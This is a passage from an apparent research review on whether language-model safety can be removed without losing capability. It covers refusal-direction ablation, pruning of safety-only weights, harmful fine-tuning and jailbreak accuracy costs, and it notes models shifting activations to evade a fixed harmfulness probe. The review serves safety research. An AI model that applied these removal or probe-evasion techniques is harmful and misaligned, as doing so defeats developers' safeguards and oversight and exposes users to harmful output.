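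Large damage immediately after removal would be strong evidence against separability in the model concerned, but it would not show whether the damage could be repaired. The repair argument depends on the last row of the table, where the result could easily be mixed. If ordinary training fully restored the test scores and lowered the ASR from 80% to 50%, safety and general capability would share some structure, but the attacker would still have a capable model that complied with half of all harmful requests.

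## Whether safety and competence share internal structure

An attacker can remove safety without damaging the model's other abilities only if some part of the model supports safe behavior and little else. Researchers look for such a part by finding the weights and activations a model uses when it refuses a request, switching some of them off, and testing what the model can still do. Nearly all of these studies use models that learned to refuse in post-training, not in pretraining.

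### A thin layer over older abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning changes the abilities a model learned in pretraining or only how the model uses them. They worked with small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. They compiled short programs directly into the weights of some networks and trained others on strings generated by artificial grammars.

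In one task, the researchers took a network that could already count how often a certain letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count a second letter. In every training string, the second letter occurred a fixed number of times more than the first, so the network could answer correctly by counting the first letter and adding that number. For example, if the first letter occurred four times and the gap was three, it would answer seven. This method fails on strings without the fixed gap.

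Fine-tuning mostly kept the old ability and added a small adjustment to its output, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The wrapper was often confined to a few weights or neurons, and removing them made the network use its old ability again. A simple classifier could still recover the old answer from the network's activations. Further training on a subset of the pretraining data revived the old ability after only a few steps. Language models trained on a collection of short stories behaved similarly.

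Jain and colleagues infer that people may accidentally strip off a model's "safety wrapper" when they fine-tune it for something else. They did not test the safety of any real assistant, and their tasks, such as counting letters, are very different from refusing to help with a fraud. The wrapper account also fits only safety that a model learned after pretraining. If a model learned safe behavior during pretraining, an attacker's training would add the wrapper, and the safe behavior might survive underneath. That might not protect the model, though, because the old abilities returned when the researchers trained the networks on tasks that required them, and an attacker has no reason to choose tasks that require refusal.

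### Weights that serve only refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, that had learned safety in post-training. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and how much to general language tasks, then picked out the weights that mattered for refusal but not for the general tasks.

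These safety-critical weights made up about 3% of the smaller model. When the researchers removed them, its ASR rose from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before, so it may have lost several points. A second search, over directions in the weights instead of individual weights, found a clearer separation between safety and general capability. In one case the ASR reached 71% on plain requests and over 90% under two kinds of adversarial pressure, while accuracy was still 58%.

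Removing safety once without damaging general capability would refute strict entanglement for a model, and this result comes close. But the six multiple-choice tests cover only part of what a model can do. Wei and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no typical refusal phrase, so their attack success rate measures whether the model stopped refusing, not whether its answers were useful to an attacker.

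In the same experiments, Wei and colleagues also found considerable overlap between refusal and general skill. When they removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, without first setting aside those that general tasks need, accuracy fell from 58% to about 35%. Removing the single most important safety direction out of 4,096 lowered accuracy to 38%. They suggest that such removals damage the model's ability to write grammatical text. Refusal and general skill overlapped more in the attention layers, which pass information between words, than in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's position separately.

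Both findings can hold in one model. Much of the internal structure a model uses to refuse also helps it read and write, but disabling the small part that serves only refusal is enough to stop the model from refusing.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, make the sharing more explicit by sorting the units of two Llama chat models, which also got their safety in post-training, into four kinds. Safety units matter only for safe behavior, utility units only for general ability, complex units for both, and redundant units for neither. Subtracting the other three groups from the total leaves about 71% of the units in one model and 85% in the other as complex, so by this count most of each network serves both purposes.

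A large group of complex units, which matter for both safety and general capability, is not strong evidence of entanglement. A unit that helps a model understand a question and write a grammatical reply will matter for refusals just as it does for recipes, so almost any model that refuses in sentences would have such a group. An attacker would look for the units that matter only for safety, and a small number of them may be enough to remove the model's safety behavior.

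*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested whether safety depends on reasoning by switching off the attention heads (units of the attention layers) most critical for reasoning, then testing the model on both reasoning and safety. The paper reports that refusals did not depend on reasoning ability and concludes that current safety training is largely superficial. It also notes that its safety task was much easier than its reasoning task, so safety might have survived the damage only because it needed less of the model. The experiment also disabled reasoning, whereas an attacker wants to remove refusal and keep reasoning.

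Post-training teaches more than refusal, and the rest may be harder to separate from general capability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to divide what alignment training adds into superficial and deeper parts. The paper found that the superficial part was large, but that knowledge related to reasoning and the use of context was also crucial. If any disposition from post-training is entangled with capability, it is more likely to be in that deeper part than in the habit of refusing.

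### Refusal in models without safety training

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in studying base models, which have had no post-training. Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of the harmful questions in one collection, respectively. Nobody had set out to teach them to refuse, so they must have learned it from pretraining text.

The researchers searched the feed-forward layers of each model for what they call a refusal circuit, a small set of units that refuses by itself and without which the rest of the model complies. Each circuit held less than 1% of the model's parameters. The circuit alone refused every harmful question, and the model without it refused none. On a second collection of questions, switching off the circuit raised the attack success rate from 48% to 91% in the Llama model, from 33% to 89% in the Qwen model and from 42% to 88%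 in the Mistral model. Switching off equally large random sets of units had a much smaller effect.

The perfect refusal score is limited evidence, because all the questions were harmful and a circuit that could only refuse would also score 100%. The search also left the attention layers in place, so it did not test whether the circuit could work without them. The rise in attack success rate is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that anything a model absorbs in pretraining is hard to remove. But these refusals were weak and accidental, and a model whose developers deliberately included safe behavior throughout its pretraining text might store that behavior differently.

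When the researchers repeated the search on the same model, they found different circuits. On average, two circuits shared 26% of their combined units, which means about 41% of the units in one were also in the other if the circuits were the same size. Random sets this small would overlap by well under 1%, so the circuits have a common core along with many units that can substitute for one another. The alternatives are probably not complete backups, because switching off a single circuit almost entirely ended refusal in the base models.

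Yu and colleagues also followed the Llama model through early safety training. At first, successive circuits were 98% alike, but after 20 saved copies the similarity had fallen to 78%. They suggest that safety training has many ways to produce refusal, and that drifting between them disturbs weights the model needs for other things. This could cause some of the safety tax.

They then confined safety training to the weights of one circuit. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered the average attack success rate by a further 2.3 percentage points with one training method and 6.5 points with another, and the models kept 99.6% of their original capability on average. Like the correction in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, this suggests that developers can avoid much of the overlap. The more overlap they avoid, the less capability an attacker loses by undoing the safety training.

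### Directions that serve both

The most direct evidence for shared structure comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. Some defenses assume that safety occupies its own subspace, a limited set of directions in the weights, and try to keep later training from disturbing it. The study examined this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, all safety-trained in post-training.

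To find the candidate subspace, the researchers subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version. This gave them the change that safety training had made, and a standard decomposition ranked its directions from the largest part of the change to the smallest. They then fine-tuned the safe models on math problems and, separately, on harmful answers. For each resulting update Δ, they kept only the part PΔ that lay along the top-ranked directions, and measured how much of it that was:

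share kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

An update of (3, 4) restricted to the first axis becomes (3, 0), so the share kept is 9/25, or 36%.

The harmful update did not lie along the top directions more than the math update did, as it should have if those directions were specific to safety. Each update lay along the top directions about as much as along random ones. Still, restricting the math update to the top directions gave better math scores than restricting it to random ones, and restricting the harmful update to the top directions gave more harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive along these directions whatever the training is for.

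Next they mixed harmful examples into the math data, at 20% harmful to 80% math, and removed the part of the update that lay along the top directions. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, so this did not give a defender a way to remove the harm and keep the math. Math accuracy also fell faster than when they removed random directions.

The study also compared the main directions of the different updates. The harmful update resembled the math update more than it resembled safety training in reverse. In models tuned on safety data alone, the math update was the closest to the safety update. The study then ran 5,000 prompts from each of several collections through the models and compared the activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to activations from math prompts.

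The contrasts were not equally strong in every model. In the mixed-data experiment with the largest Qwen model, math accuracy differed by no more than a point between the top directions and random ones. The harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5, differed by 0.12 to 0.16 when the directions covered between a quarter and three quarters of the total. The choice of directions therefore affected harm more than math in that model, as it would if some of them were specific to safety.

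A larger problem is that an attacker needs one change to the weights that stops refusal and leaves other abilities intact, whereas a defender needs a subspace that contains all of safety and nothing else. Ponkshe and colleagues give good reasons to think that no such subspace exists, at least among the linear ones they tested. Ranking directions by how much safety training changed them is a poor way to find the change an attacker needs, because the largest differences may concern tone, format and instruction-following. Wei and colleagues excluded whatever general tasks needed from their search, and they found a change of this kind. The experiments that trained models separately on math and on harmful data measured math only in the models trained on math, so they do not show how much the harmful training reduced general ability.

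### Spread out is not the same as entangled

A disposition can involve every weight in a model and still be separable. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and that

safety = w₁ + w₂
capability = w₁ − w₂

Both weights affect both safety and capability, so a search for safety-only weights would find none. But raising each weight by 0.1 raises safety by 0.2 and leaves capability unchanged, and lowering each by 0.1 reduces safety by 0.2, again without changing capability. If safety and capability both depended on w₁ alone, they would be completely entangled, even though only one weight affected safety. Entanglement therefore depends on whether some change to the weights alters safety while leaving capability unchanged, not on how many weights affect safety.

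This applies to each kind of measurement above. The large complex group in Li and Kim's sorting shows that many units contribute to both safety and competence, as in the first example, but it gives little evidence about whether some change could separate the two. Ponkshe and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing directions, but they compare only the most prominent ones.

Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head of a Llama 2 chat model to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate, so many heads carried information about harmfulness, but the model's refusals depended on a small fraction of its weights. Removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers reduced refusals less than removing the safety-only weights did.

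A training method from September 2026 made models safer without any obvious component that someone could remove to undo the training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with two models that complied with harmful requests, a Llama 3 model whose refusals the researchers had removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. The researchers trained each model using the score from a probe, a small classifier that looked for signs of harmfulness in the model's activations. They updated the probe as the model changed. With a fixed probe, the model's activations shifted until the probe missed them, and the model kept giving harmful answers.

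The models started out as finished assistants, so this is post-training safety, but it differs from ordinary refusal in that at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals in the versions the researchers selected. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for a chicken dish that it praised as "a bomb". Many other answers were broken text, particularly from the Mistral model. The researchers could still train a new probe to detect harmfulness inside the models about as well as before.

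They then tested whether further changes would undo the safety, scoring harmful answers from 0 to 1. They first edited the weights to suppress the refusal direction, which raised the score of an ordinary Llama 3 assistant from 0.09 to 0.76. The same edit changed the scores of models trained against up-to-date probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. For a variant that rebuilt its probe from scratch at every step, the score rose by about 0.2 in three of its four cases.

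The results were different after further training. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone raised the score of one of the Llama models trained against probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary assistant stayed at 0.12. When the fine-tuning data included harmful conversations, every model scored at least 0.66.

The models' resistance to editing does not show that their safety was entangled with their general ability. The edit targets a direction that carries refusal, and these models rarely refuse, so it had little to act on. Harmless training removed their safety, which should have been hard if it had rested on the same structure as their general ability. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the safety may have been a small update on top of a model inclined to comply, and that further training overrode it. That would make the safety a wrapper in the sense of Jain and colleagues,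 though one that was difficult to locate.

### How unrelated training reaches safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* explains how harmless training can affect safety even though safety seems to depend on few directions, as in the 3% result. If safety were sensitive to 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, a random update would have, on average, about one seven-millionth of its squared length along those directions.

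The paper's explanation has three conditions. The first, low-rank sensitivity, is that safety depends on a few directions, and even small movements along them damage it badly. The second, initial orthogonality, is that training on the new task initially moves at right angles to those directions. The third, curvature coupling, is that the shape of the new task's loss bends the path of training toward them.

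A simplified version of the mathematics shows what follows. Let x be the distance the weights have moved along the sensitive directions, and let λ measure how steeply safety gets worse along them. For short distances, the loss of safety is about ½λx². At the start, training has no speed in these directions, but the bend in its path acts like a sideways acceleration, γ. A ball thrown horizontally has no downward speed at first either, and it still falls ½gt² in time t. In the same way, x grows as ½γt², so

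loss of safety ≈ ½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴ / 8

The paper proves that, under its conditions, the loss early in training grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where t is training time. Under this quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound on the harm by 16. A model could therefore look safe after a short fine-tuning run and be unsafe after a run only a few times longer. A defense that checks only the direction of the first step would not detect the problem.

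The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats the starting model as already perfect at each of its safety skills, though the paper says weaker conditions would be enough, and it covers only a region close to the starting weights. It also assumes that the new task is coupled to safety, and the strength of that coupling has to be measured in each model. But the theory does not depend on when the model learned to be safe, so a disposition from pretraining would be exposed to the same drift if it met the same three conditions.

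The law also describes how changes to other abilities disturb safety, whereas entanglement requires that removing safety disturb other abilities. The same drift could affect a general ability during an attack, but an attacker who wants a useful model would watch for that.

One experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that drift along sensitive directions doesn't fully explain how fine-tuning removes safety. They ranked the weights of a Llama 2 chat model by importance for safety, froze the top two thirds, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions. After ten examples, the attack success rate was 23%, compared with 53% when nothing was frozen. After a hundred, it was 89%, compared with 94%. Wei and colleagues think that fine-tuning may have built new pathways around the old safety mechanism. The result does not refute the theory, because sensitive directions need not correspond to individual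 weights.

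## How much capability is lost when safeguards are removed

Wei and colleagues stopped a chat model from refusing while preserving most of its test accuracy. Other researchers tested larger and newer models, and the altered versions usually scored within four points of the originals in English. Models that reason at length before answering lost more. All of these models learned to refuse in post-training, so their losses are mainly useful as a baseline for judging models that learned safety earlier.

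### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model they found a single direction that separated the two averages and controlled refusal. Erasing the part of the activations along this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones, including, in one model, a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

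An attacker can make the same change permanently in the weights without further training. After this edit, the largest Qwen model complied with 78% of 159 harmful requests, up from 8.5%. The largest Llama 2 model complied with 63%. It complied with 4% when the developer's standard safety instructions came before the request, but an attacker can leave those out.

Arditi and colleagues then gave the original and altered models three common tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). In the largest model from each of five families, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. If these tests cover the abilities that matter, the largest Llama 2 model lost much of its safety with no measurable loss of capability, which could not happen if safety and capability were strictly entangled.

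The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and although most of these drops are individually within the margin of error, they occurred in all five models. The test includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory may have lost knowledge, or it may have become more willing to say things it could identify as false, which would be a loss of safety rather than capability. The researchers cite earlier work in which harmful fine-tuning lowered scores on the same test, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the method of removal.

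### Newer models in several languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, August 2026) measured a larger loss, although its purpose was to find how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness to speakers of different languages. This required a version of each model without safety training, so the study compared four popular open models with publicly available copies whose refusal direction someone had already removed.

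On general tests in English, the altered Llama 3.3 model scored less than a point below the original, and the other three altered models scored about two and a half points below theirs. Across seven languages, the altered models scored lower than the originals in 25 of 28 comparisons. The average loss was 0.4 points for Llama 3.3, 0.8 for Qwen2.5, 2.6 for Qwen3 and 3.8 for Gemma 3. A caption in the paper describes these differences as losses caused by safety training, but they are the original model's score minus the altered model's, so a positive difference means the altered model did worse.

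The models that lost more safety also lost more capability on average across languages, as one would expect if safety and general ability partly overlap. On harmful prompts in English, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 30% for Llama 3.3, from 7% to 66% for Qwen2.5, from 7% to 79% for Qwen3 and from 5% to 84% for Gemma 3. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in size, developer and training. The small capability loss in Llama 3.3 is weak evidence that removing safeguards does not reduce capability, because the altered model still answered about 70% of the harmful prompts safely.

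Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that removing a model's refusal direction may reduce its general ability, and that further training may restore it. They cite only a forum thread for this, but their own scores support the claim that removal can reduce ability.

### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying in the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought first and can decide whether to refuse at any point in it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts each. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Its choice to refuse or comply was much more consistent across answers that followed the same chain than across all answers to the same prompt, so the reasoning affects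 whether a model refuses.

The researchers then examined prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In a small DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome usually emerged gradually over the whole chain. Refusal in that model looks less like a small choice at the start of a reply, which is how critics of the entanglement argument describe it.

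Removing the refusal direction worked less reliably on these models. The researchers tested it on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, and scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. They tried two versions of the edit on each model, and the better version gave an average score between 0.56 and 0.89, depending on the model. The edit also typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that had solved 80% of the problems would then solve between 56% and 76%.

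This is the strongest sign of entanglement among these measurements. If a model decides whether to refuse by reasoning about the request, an edit that disrupts the decision may well disrupt its reasoning about other things. The developer of the two DeepSeek models documents no separate safety training for them. They learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and they may have picked up some of its refusals from the same examples. Learning both together would be close to what supporters of early safety propose, although here it would have happened in post-training.

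The result still doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the version of each edit that produced the most compliance while keeping the output coherent, and did not look for the one that best preserved reasoning. An attacker might accept slightly less compliance in return for a more capable model, or use a different method.

The table gives test scores in percent. It lists only some of the results from Arditi and colleagues and the English results from Yoon and colleagues.

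| Model | Removal | Test | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | MMLU | 63.0 | 63.1 | Original model and its margin of error |
| Llama 2 70B | Same | GSM8K | 53.0 | 54.5 | Same |
| Qwen 72B | Same | MMLU | 77.2 | 76.5 | Same |
| Llama 3 70B | Same | GSM8K | 91.2 | 90.8 | Same |
| Yi 34B | Same | MMLU | 74.9 | 73.5 | Same |
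| Yi 34B | Same | TruthfulQA | 55.4 | 51.9 | Same |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Refusal direction (Yoon and colleagues) | General tests | 77.8 | 77.1 | Original model |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same | General tests | 79.2 | 76.7 | Original model |
| Gemma 3 27B | Same | General tests | 75.6 | 73.2 | Original model |
| Qwen3 32B | Same | General tests | 72.3 | 69.9 | Original model |
| Llama 2 7B | Weights that serve only refusal (Wei and colleagues) | Average of six tests | 58 | Above 50 | Less selective removal, which left about 35 |
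| Four reasoning models | Refusal direction (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Harmless reasoning tests | Not comparable | 5–30% lower | Original model |

### Getting past refusal with a prompt

Some attackers leave the weights alone and use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. Any loss of ability then comes from the prompt, not from damage to the model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Few people can judge the quality of bomb instructions, so the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers, such as math problems. They then used eight kinds of attack to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were right.

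They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that is missing from the answers the attack obtains:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

A fall from 60% to 57% is a loss of 3 points but a tax of 5%, so a tax looks larger than the same loss given in points. The original model is the one before the researchers trained it to refuse, and the calculation excludes questions that the attacked model still refuses.

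All the attacks got past the refusals in math, but the resulting loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was largest for attacks that heavily rewrote the question, and smallest for one that left the question unchanged and put many examples in front of it. An attack can therefore have a success rate near 100% even when nearly all the answers it produces are wrong. Because one attack caused almost no loss, the large losses were due to the other attacks' methods, and the models' abilities were intact throughout.

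### Why removal can raise a score

Removal can give back some of the safety tax. If it gives back an amount r and does an amount d of new damage, then

capability loss = d − r

Suppose safety training lowered a model's score from 62% to 60%, and removing the safeguards restores those two points but does three points of damage. The model then scores 59%, a net loss of one point. With only one point of damage, it would score 61%, higher than before removal. The score can therefore fall only slightly despite considerable damage, or rise even though removal did some harm.

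Refusals of harmless questions raise r without changing the model's knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. In one set of 100 harmless English questions that sound dangerous, Gemma 3 refused 15 before its safeguards were removed and one afterward. In a harder set, it refused 22 before and none afterward. On a test with many such questions, removing safeguards could raise the score even if it made every other answer slightly worse.

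Removing safeguards from Gemma 3 made it refuse less often, but its answers were also judged less helpful. Yoon and colleagues had another language model compare answers from the original and altered versions of each model on three sets of questions, where a score of 50% means the two versions did equally well. On the English questions, the altered Llama 3.3 scored 50%, but the altered Qwen2.5 scored only 28% and the altered Gemma 3 only 18%. Yoon and colleagues treat this score as a measure of how much safety training reduces helpfulness, but a score below 50% means that the safety-trained model did better. They mainly study how the score differs between languages.

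Some of the gap may be due to answer length. The altered Gemma model's English answers were typically about 30% shorter than the original's, and the judge may have preferred longer answers. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the differences between languages shrank by roughly 30%.

To separate the damage from the returned tax, an experiment needs a third model that had the same post-training without the safety examples. Yoon and colleagues trained a pair of models that nearly meets this requirement. Both started from the same Qwen base model and learned from the same 60,000 general instructions in several languages. One was also trained on 20,000 more general instructions, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. On borderline questions in English, the judge preferred the model without safety training 58% of the time, so safety training made the model somewhat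 worse there. In the four other languages they compared, the figure averaged 42%, so the safety-trained model did better. The researchers could have estimated d and r separately if they had also removed refusal from the safety-trained model, but they did not.

Other evidence suggests that the alignment tax is small, at least on ordinary tests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the refusal parts of the answers used in safety training and found almost no change in scores on six general benchmarks. Learning to refuse is therefore unlikely to reduce a model's ability, but other parts of safety training might. Nikolić and colleagues argue that the tax is at most small because their best attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy. However, most of their models had only been trained or told to refuse a single subject, which is much less than full safety training.

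Safety training may reduce capability more in reasoning models than in others. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made such models worse at reasoning. If that is true of the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues edited, removing the safeguards may have restored some ability, so the damage it did may exceed the net loss of 5–30%. This matters less for the two DeepSeek models, which had no documented safety training of their own.

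### Why the figures are uncertain

Most of the tests in the table use short questions, which are poor at detecting small amounts of damage. Suppose an edit lowers a model's chance of getting each step of a problem right from 99.8% to 99.5%. On a one-step question, the difference is too small to notice. On a problem with 50 steps, the chance of getting everything right falls from about 90% (0.998⁵⁰) to about 78% (0.995⁵⁰). This may partly explain why reasoning tests showed larger losses. Yoon and colleagues left the coding and translation parts out of their general tests, so their scores don't measure losses in those skills.

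A test score can even rise while a model becomes much less useful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Training on multiple-choice science questions raised one Qwen model's accuracy on a test of such questions from 78% to 87% and another's from 86% to 91%, but afterward the models tended to answer open-ended questions with a single letter.

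The automatic safety judge classified many of these single-letter replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% in the first model and from 7% to 36% in the second. Fine-tuning had made both models worse at writing sentences, but a researcher who looked only at the science test and the safety judge would conclude that it had removed safety and improved the models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied well-meant fine-tuning, but the same mistake could occur in studies of deliberate attacks, where it would make removing safeguards look more successful and less damaging to capability than it was.

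They recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case a separate and much older one. Broken or rambling text tends to score high. This check takes little compute and would catch single-letter answers, but fluent text can still be wrong. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, like those Nikolić and colleagues used.

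The result also depends on the safety test. In the same study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a Llama model trained on math problems looked safer than the original on one collection of harmful questions and less safe on another. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned five small models on harmful examples. On one set of requests, every model's ASR rose from below 9% to about 97%. The average harmfulness of the answers, rated from 0 to 1, was 0.85 on one collection of requests and 0.31 on another. A two-point capability loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly safety was removed, and on which requests.

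The table also lacks a control for the damage that changing a model can cause in general. Fine-tuning a model on almost anything can make it worse at something else. If harmful fine-tuning lowers a score by five points and the same amount of harmless fine-tuning lowers it by four, only one point of the loss is related to safety. For a direct edit, the equivalent control is an equally large change that leaves refusal alone. If that change lowers the score as much as removing refusal does, the loss comes from editing in general and does not show that safety shares structure with capability.

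Nikolić and colleagues used a control of this kind for prompts. To trigger a model's own refusals, they reworded math problems to involve bombs and other dangerous things. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form. Errors on the dangerous versions of those problems were therefore unlikely to come from the odd wording.

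Comparing two models fairly requires removing the same amount of safety from both. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, Gemma 3 lost more capability than Llama 3.3, but it also answered 84% of harmful prompts unsafely after its safeguards were removed, compared with 30% for Llama 3.3. Researchers could apply a removal method at several strengths, plot each model's test score against its ASR, and compare the capability losses at the same ASR. They could use an ASR of 80%, for example, which the altered Llama model never came near.

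## Whether safety learned in pretraining is harder to remove

The models in those removal experiments learned to refuse in post-training, so supporters of early safety training can reply that nobody has tested their claim. Models that saw safe text in pretraining or midtraining usually stay safe longer than ordinary models under benign further training. It is less clear that learning safety early is the reason, and we learn very little from these experiments about how much capability an attacker would lose by removing that safety.

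### Rewriting the pretraining text

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on up to 600 billion tokens, after scoring web pages for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They rewrote pages scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, then rewrote those conversations as articles on the ethics of the request. Every model then had the same post-training, in which about a tenth of the data taught refusal.

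Before post-training, a model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model pretrained with all the safe text. Post-training brought both rates close to zero. The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems, with no harmful or safety examples.

| Pretraining text | ASR after math fine-tuning |
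|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |

Pretraining on the safest pages alone left the model less safe than pretraining on everything, which fits the critics' point about the knowledge needed to refuse. Adding each kind of safe text then lowered the attack success rate. The researchers added the texts in only one order, so the 5.1-point drop that came with the ethics articles might have been larger or smaller if those articles had come first.

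Maini and colleagues also scattered a special marker through harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to predict it near harmful text. While the model writes an answer, a modified search procedure can then discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. After math fine-tuning, the ASR was about 8% when the marker was in the pretraining data, and about 30% when pretraining was ordinary and the marker was introduced only in post-training.

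The model with ordinary pretraining may also have been trained without the rewritten text, which lowers the ASR by itself, so this may be weaker evidence for early training than it appears. *Beyond Safe Data* adds that the marker is much less effective without the modified search. An attacker who runs the model can leave that search out, just as they could leave out an external filter.

The two kinds of model also differ in how much safety text they learned from. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web pages, and their post-training used about 200,000 general conversations. If each had a thousand tokens, which is a guess, the refusals would total roughly 20 million tokens. The model that learned safety in pretraining would then have seen about 5,000 times as much safety text, and any advantage it has could come from that larger amount.

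### Changing when the safe text begins

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the model size and the kinds of safe text from that experiment but varied when they introduced the rewritten pages and refusals. Their models trained on only the safest pages for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, then on a mix that included the rewritten pages and refusals, with or without the marker. A fourth model trained on only the safest pages throughout.

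| Start of the rewritten text | Tokens in that stage | Average of seven capability tests | TriviaQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

With an ordinary search procedure, the models that started at 20% or 60% were often the safest, both before and after post-training. After fine-tuning on math, the model that started at 20% did best. With the modified search, the model that started at 0% was the safest, probably because it had the most training in connecting the marker with harmful text.

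The model that saw safety text from the start (0%) was not always the safest, so Sam and colleagues argue that the amount of safe text can't be all that matters. They acknowledge, though, that their design changes the amount along with the timing. The result also fits poorly with the idea that models learn their earliest lessons most deeply. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety text at the start may teach shallow rules, while a model that already knows a lot about language and the world can connect the same text to what it knows. That would be a form of sharing between safety and general capability, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

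Chance may also explain part of the pattern. The reported spread in ASR seems to come from sampling answers five times, which would not capture variation between pretraining runs. The paper shows its ASRs mainly in graphs without printed values, so it is hard to judge whether the advantage of the middle starting points is larger than that variation.

The model that learned from rewritten pages throughout scored about twice as high on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, as the model that never saw them. The rewritten pages evidently taught it facts, so it learned facts and attitudes from the same words, as supporters of early safety propose. But it could still have stored the two separately. Testing this would require removing the attitudes and checking whether the facts were lost too.

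Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell safe web text from harmful text using the models' activations. The classifiers did better on models that had started earlier, especially those that had the marker. This cleaner separation may mean that safety sits deeper in these models, but it could just as well make safety easier to edit out, because the earlier work on refusal directions relied on a clear separation between harmful and harmless requests.

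### Stories about how AI systems behave

The synthetic stories about well-behaved AI in *Alignment Pretraining* teach a different disposition from refusal. The fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 9% was measured in base models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which consisted of about four billion tokens of sample conversations, then training on preferred answers. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

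The effect of pretraining therefore lasted through post-training, but its direction could change. Another model, trained on stories in which AI systems behave badly, made misaligned choices more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51% against 45%) but less often afterward. The researchers think that early examples of bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct that behavior.

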